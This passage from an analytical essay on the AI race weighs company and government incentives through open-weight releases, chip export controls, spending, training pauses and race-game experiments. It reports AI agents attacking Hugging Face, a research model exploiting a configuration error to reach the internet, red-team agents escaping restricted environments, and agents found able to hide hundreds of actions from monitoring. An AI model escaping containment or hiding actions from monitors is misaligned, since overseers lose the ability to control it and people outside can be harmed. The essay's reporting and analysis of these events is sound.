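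OpenRouter's data exaggerate the shift to Chinese models because the service attracts customers who compare prices. UA.News reports that Chinese laboratories' models generated about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2026, but that American models still had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run open models on their own computers.

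The prediction about spending was less accurate. In Taylor's market, R1 should have reduced the incentive to upgrade or left it unchanged. Yet within three weeks of its release, Alphabet told investors that it planned about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before.

A profit-seeking company could still behave this way, because Taylor holds the number of customers fixed. In the worked example, the open model's improvement from $10 to $15 a day halves the company's revenue from 1,000 to 500 (in millions of dollars). If the number of customers also quadruples, revenue rises to 2,000, and the upgrade adds 4,000 instead of 1,000. Companies that expected cheaper AI to bring in many more users therefore had a good reason to build. Data centres serve customers as well as train models, so capital spending is a poor measure of how hard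 a company is racing. The spending after R1 fits ordinary profit-seeking and the pursuit of a decisive lead equally well.

### Who releases weights, and when

On the day OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*). In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

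OpenAI's release of an open model fits a profit motive quite well, even though a company that sells closed models shouldn't want better free ones. In Taylor's market, only the best open model affects the company's revenue. If that model is worth $10 a day, a company with a $20 closed model can release a $9 or $10 model and lose nothing, but releasing a $15 model would halve its revenue. Once Chinese developers had improved the best open models available, OpenAI could release a similar one with little loss of revenue and gain goodwill and influence over developers. It also launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days later. However, the release would also fit a company that wanted prestige or had changed its mind.

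Meta moved in the other direction. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg promoted the open Llama models and said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. By July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Nobel and colleagues note. In 2026, the company moved from Llama to Muse Spark, a closed model, and later released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Mladenovic and colleagues' rule that laggards publish and leaders don't would explain the move to a closed model if Meta expected to get closer to the leaders. However, Meta had also hired new leaders and spent much more on AI, and either change could have led to the same decision.

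Companies that supply chips and computing power for AI models have behaved as the table predicts. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models broaden demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Nvidia is expanding its own family of open models, and Amazon, which rents out computing power, released its first in late 2026. An analyst cited by UA.News thinks open models could bring such companies more business but says lasting revenue from the models is still uncertain.

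In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026) describes a rift in the industry over how to develop and govern AI. Anthropic, which sells closed models, declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that capable open models could help people make biological weapons. His argument may well be right, but it suits his company's interests, so we can't infer his motive from it.

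OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, yet both eventually signed. The blogger thezvi dismisses this as empty talk in *AI #179 Part 2*, since the companies gave up nothing by signing. I mostly agree. A signature is much weaker evidence than a company's choice of which weights to release, and neither company released the weights of its best models.

### Chips and open models as state policy

American export controls are the clearest sign that a state wants something its companies don't. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to Nvidia. A government that cared only about its citizens' prosperity would normally welcome the profit from these sales, and would refuse them only if it expected China's gain to hurt its own country later, militarily or commercially.

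But the controls have gaps. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Washington allows some chips to be sold under licence, including Nvidia's H200. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

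Grieco's formula, in which a state values its own gain g and dislikes its rival's advantage h − g, can accommodate both policies. Suppose that selling an older chip brings the United States 5 and China 10, and that selling the best chip brings them 6 and 30. If the state's sensitivity to that advantage, k, is 0.5, the first sale is worth 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the second 6 − 0.5 × 24 = −6, so the government sells the older chip and withholds the best one. But an analyst can almost always find a k that fits after the event, and lobbying by Nvidia would explain the licences just as well.

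The American government's support for open models seems harder to reconcile with a wish for a decisive lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models and lets developers decide whether to release them. A year later, the White House decided to exempt open models from its voluntary safety tests, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In November 2026, a White House official told Reuters that strong support for open models was "clear and long-standing policy".

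thezvi quotes a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met with several labs to discuss helping American open models reach parity with Chinese ones. The explanation may be the same as for gpt-oss. An American release that only matches the best Chinese open model gives China's engineers little they don't already have, and it may win back customers who would otherwise depend on Chinese developers. A government that wanted a decisive lead could therefore support open models up to parity, but it should be much less enthusiastic if an American company proposed to release the weights of a much stronger model.

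China's policy is closer to what a government would choose if it wanted AI to be widely used. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan also promotes open-source development, as Mladenovic and colleagues' rule would predict for a country that is behind. China's proposed export controls cover only the strongest models, as we'd expect if Beijing thought its companies were getting close to the lead. But DeepSeek and MiniMax could keep releasing models, so the proposal is weak evidence of this at most.

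### What governments say and what they pay for

If American officials believe that the winner of AI wins everything, they are spending remarkably little on frontier training. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports, for example, that three companies would contribute more than $1 billion to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science, while the federal budget was expected to add $100 million. Washington was deliberately asking the owners of chips and data centres to pay most of the cost while it cut public research budgets.

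Companies spend on a different scale. thezvi describes a planned OpenAI data centre in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion, of which $350 billion would go on Nvidia chips.

| Project | Amount | Share of the Ohio project's possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected federal money for the Genesis Mission | $0.1 billion | 0.02% |
| South Korea's planned frontier model | $3.48 billion | 0.7% |
| US government's 43 equity deals, in all industries | about $30 billion | 6% |

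The comparison is rough because companies may never finish the Ohio project and governments don't publish all their military spending. The equity figure comes from Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* and includes stakes in mines, oil and quantum computing. Still, no plausible correction would make public spending on frontier training look large.

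American policy on open models shows the same gap between stated support and spending. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House left open-weight AI off its August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Three months later, two Republican committee chairs were still asking the administration to give American developers of open models more access to computing power. That access would cost the government money, unlike exempting a model from a voluntary test.

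Low spending doesn't prove that a government places a low value on a lead. Even a government that wants a lead more than anything else has little reason to pay for it if private companies will build the best models anyway. Suppose companies would spend $100 billion on their own and produce a lead worth $1 trillion to the state. The state would get that lead without spending anything. We can infer the government's payoff from its spending only when companies would do less than the government wants.

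### Companies pause and a president refuses to

Something like this happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Anthropic also paused some of its training that year.

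Altman and Amodei both backed proposals to pace development so that safety could keep up. Trump rejected the idea, citing competition with China and repeating his slogan about winning AI, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. This appears to contradict the prediction that danger should restrain governments more than companies.

But the September pause lasted only 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)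 adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

We can estimate the cost of such a pause with Gan's model of three equal companies. If a company falls 11 days behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 32.7%. If the prize makes up half of the company's value, it loses about 0.9% of that value. The pause is therefore worthwhile for the company if it makes a disaster that would destroy the company about one percentage point less likely. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so a purely selfish owner could easily have thought the pause worthwhile. The strength of the contest in Gan's model is an assumption, but the cost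 would still be modest if the contest were twice as strong.

The eleven-day pause didn't threaten the American lead much either. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by four months, about ten times as long as the pause, and other American companies could keep training. We therefore can't infer from Trump's reaction how he would respond if companies stopped for a year.

The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Altman and Amodei were discussing a slowdown that would include their competitors, though Altman said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration", as thezvi records. A profit-seeking company can want such a slowdown even if it would never slow down alone, and a leading company might like rules that keep smaller rivals behind it. Trump was thinking about China, and he can't impose rules on Chinese companies as he could on American ones. So a company and a government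 might disagree even if they had the same preferences.

OpenAI and government officials also had different information. OpenAI's engineers watched their own agents escape, while officials mostly heard about it later. And a company is more exposed than a government to lawsuits and lost customers when its model attacks someone.

Trump also did more about the danger than his slogans suggest, though most of it required little sacrifice. At the end of September, he met the heads of the leading AI companies, which signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. That same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but not on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On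 AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese one about "AI".

Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two leaders then agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement after the meeting included this. At a summit during the same trip, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it".

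This combination could come from a government playing chicken, which talks tough while quietly reducing the risk of a crash, or from one that isn't very worried and wants to look responsible. Neither state promised to train less or allow inspections, so we can't distinguish these explanations yet. A restriction that reduced Washington's lead would be much better evidence. There may already be a small example, since thezvi mentions in passing that the government used export controls to temporarily shut down Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

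### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

With so few real cases, experiments might help. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more points. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

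Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of losing everything. A player who always chose Unsafe reached the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time reached half that risk. Only winners and players who tied faced this risk. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. They chose Unsafe somewhat more often (by about a third of a standard deviation) in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

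The researchers then explored what else might explain the choices and found that the rival's last move mattered most. Among participants who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was less consistent. This table converts the coefficients of their fullest model into odds.

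| Last round | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 1.34 times as high |
| Participant chose Safe, rival Unsafe | 1.08 times as high |
| Participant chose Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.84 times as high |
| Both chose Unsafe | 0.81 times as high |

So the paper's title mainly describes what happened after both players had been safe. Even that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the model left out participants' first moves (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these results are exploratory and shouldn't be read as causal.

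The rules also gave laggards a good reason to take risks. A player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe, earn 1.4 extra points and face no risk. A player who was sure to win a nine-round race had about 110 points at stake. With a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe round reduced that player's expected score by about 11 points. This difference can explain why the second player would be more careful, even without fear. A start-up facing bankruptcy is in a similar position to the first player, but a state that would suffer from a catastrophe whoever caused it still has something to lose.

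*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models. Both researchers from the first study were on the team. In two-player races, they compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most models' play varied much less than people's.

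The effect of falling behind also varied among the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When told that its executive liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position unless it received such a description. Leaders may look reckless partly because choosing Unsafe helped them take the lead.

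It's also doubtful how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but we can't assume their choices reflect careful strategy without checking.

Participants in both studies played companies, so neither study can show whether governments behave differently. A better test would have one group play companies and another play governments, with the same payoffs. If the two groups still took different risks, participants would be attaching their own values to the roles.

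### Whose utility function?

We have been treating each company and each government as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Graham Allison challenged this assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), arguing that a government's actions can come from the routines of its organisations or from bargaining among officials who want different things. For instance, Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites in the same visible pattern they used at home. If Moscow wanted secrecy, this is hard to explain unless the crews were following their usual procedures.

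American AI policy in 2026 is similarly divided. The White House exempted open models from safety tests. Lawmakers wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, while the administration considered only requiring American companies to disclose when they use them. The Commerce Department handled support for American developers, and the Treasury secretary was the spokesman for the talks with China. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner wanted America to win the race but not with "no guardrails at all", and Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development. Elections will affect which of these views becomes policy.

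This is a deeper problem than disagreement. Imagine that three departments vote on what to do, with these invented preferences.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leave it to companies | Subsidise open models | State-run project |
| Commerce | Subsidise open models | State-run project | Leave it to companies |
| Defence | State-run project | Leave it to companies | Subsidise open models |

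Two of the three departments prefer leaving AI development to companies over subsidising open models, two prefer subsidising open models over a state-run project, and two prefer a state-run project over leaving development to companies. Each department's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so no utility function can describe the government as a whole. Its policy would depend on who decided which options came up for a vote.

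A president who can overrule everyone avoids the circle, and the government's utility function is then roughly his own. This makes the description more accurate, but it holds for less time because the next president may want something else.

Companies have fewer problems of this kind. Shareholders may have different goals, but nearly all want their shares to be worth more, and a company that ignores profit for long runs out of money. I therefore trust predictions about a company's prices more than predictions about a government's AI policy.

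Frontier AI companies are unusual, though. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. In November 2023, its board removed Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors objected. The directors, staff and investors didn't share a single payoff. Employees are still trying to influence the pace of development, and in July 2026 Altman called a staff petition in favour of pacing "very important". An observer who saw OpenAI slow down that summer couldn't know whether its owners expected a pause to be profitable or its managers feared losing their engineers.

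### When states and companies mix

Some actors are partly company and partly state. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company with such a contract has a reason to build what the military wants even if no other customer would pay for it. But these sums are far less than what the companies spend, so they probably affect which tools the companies build more than how fast they race.

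Public ownership could matter more. The US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on its board. The stake was once worth as much as $61 billion, though Mint reports that it later fell to about $41 billion. When *TIME* asked Trump whether he would have the government buy stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic too, he said "I might" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to CoinGape, OpenAI had discussed offering the government 5%, while Anthropic had held no such talks.

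At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If a strong open model then reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion, which would give it a reason to dislike the open models it now supports. The stake would change little for a government that cares equally about every citizen's income, since it already counted the profits of American shareholders. It would matter to officials who care more about the public budget or want to announce a gain. The government also expected to become a shareholder in Nvidia, which benefits from open models, so its investments might give it reasons both to favor and to dislike them.

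Governments can influence companies they don't own, and companies can influence governments. After Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in 2026, the board reinstated him in November. Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance personally intervened, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Straits Times. thezvi describes Leading the Future, a lobbying group with about $100 million, as mainly representing OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If companies help choose the politicians who set AI policy, a government may seem to share the companies' goals simply because they paid for the campaign.

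A state-run project would remove the company's payoff. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. A government that wanted a decisive lead above all else should have found this attractive. But TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump gave a flat no when *TIME* asked him about nationalising the leading laboratories.

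His refusal is only weak evidence against the idea that he wants control above all. Private companies are building the models with their own money, and a government that nationalised them now would have to pay for that work and might lose the best engineers. It can wait because it keeps the power to step in later. The refusal would be much stronger evidence if a company were about to get a decisive lead and the government still left it alone.
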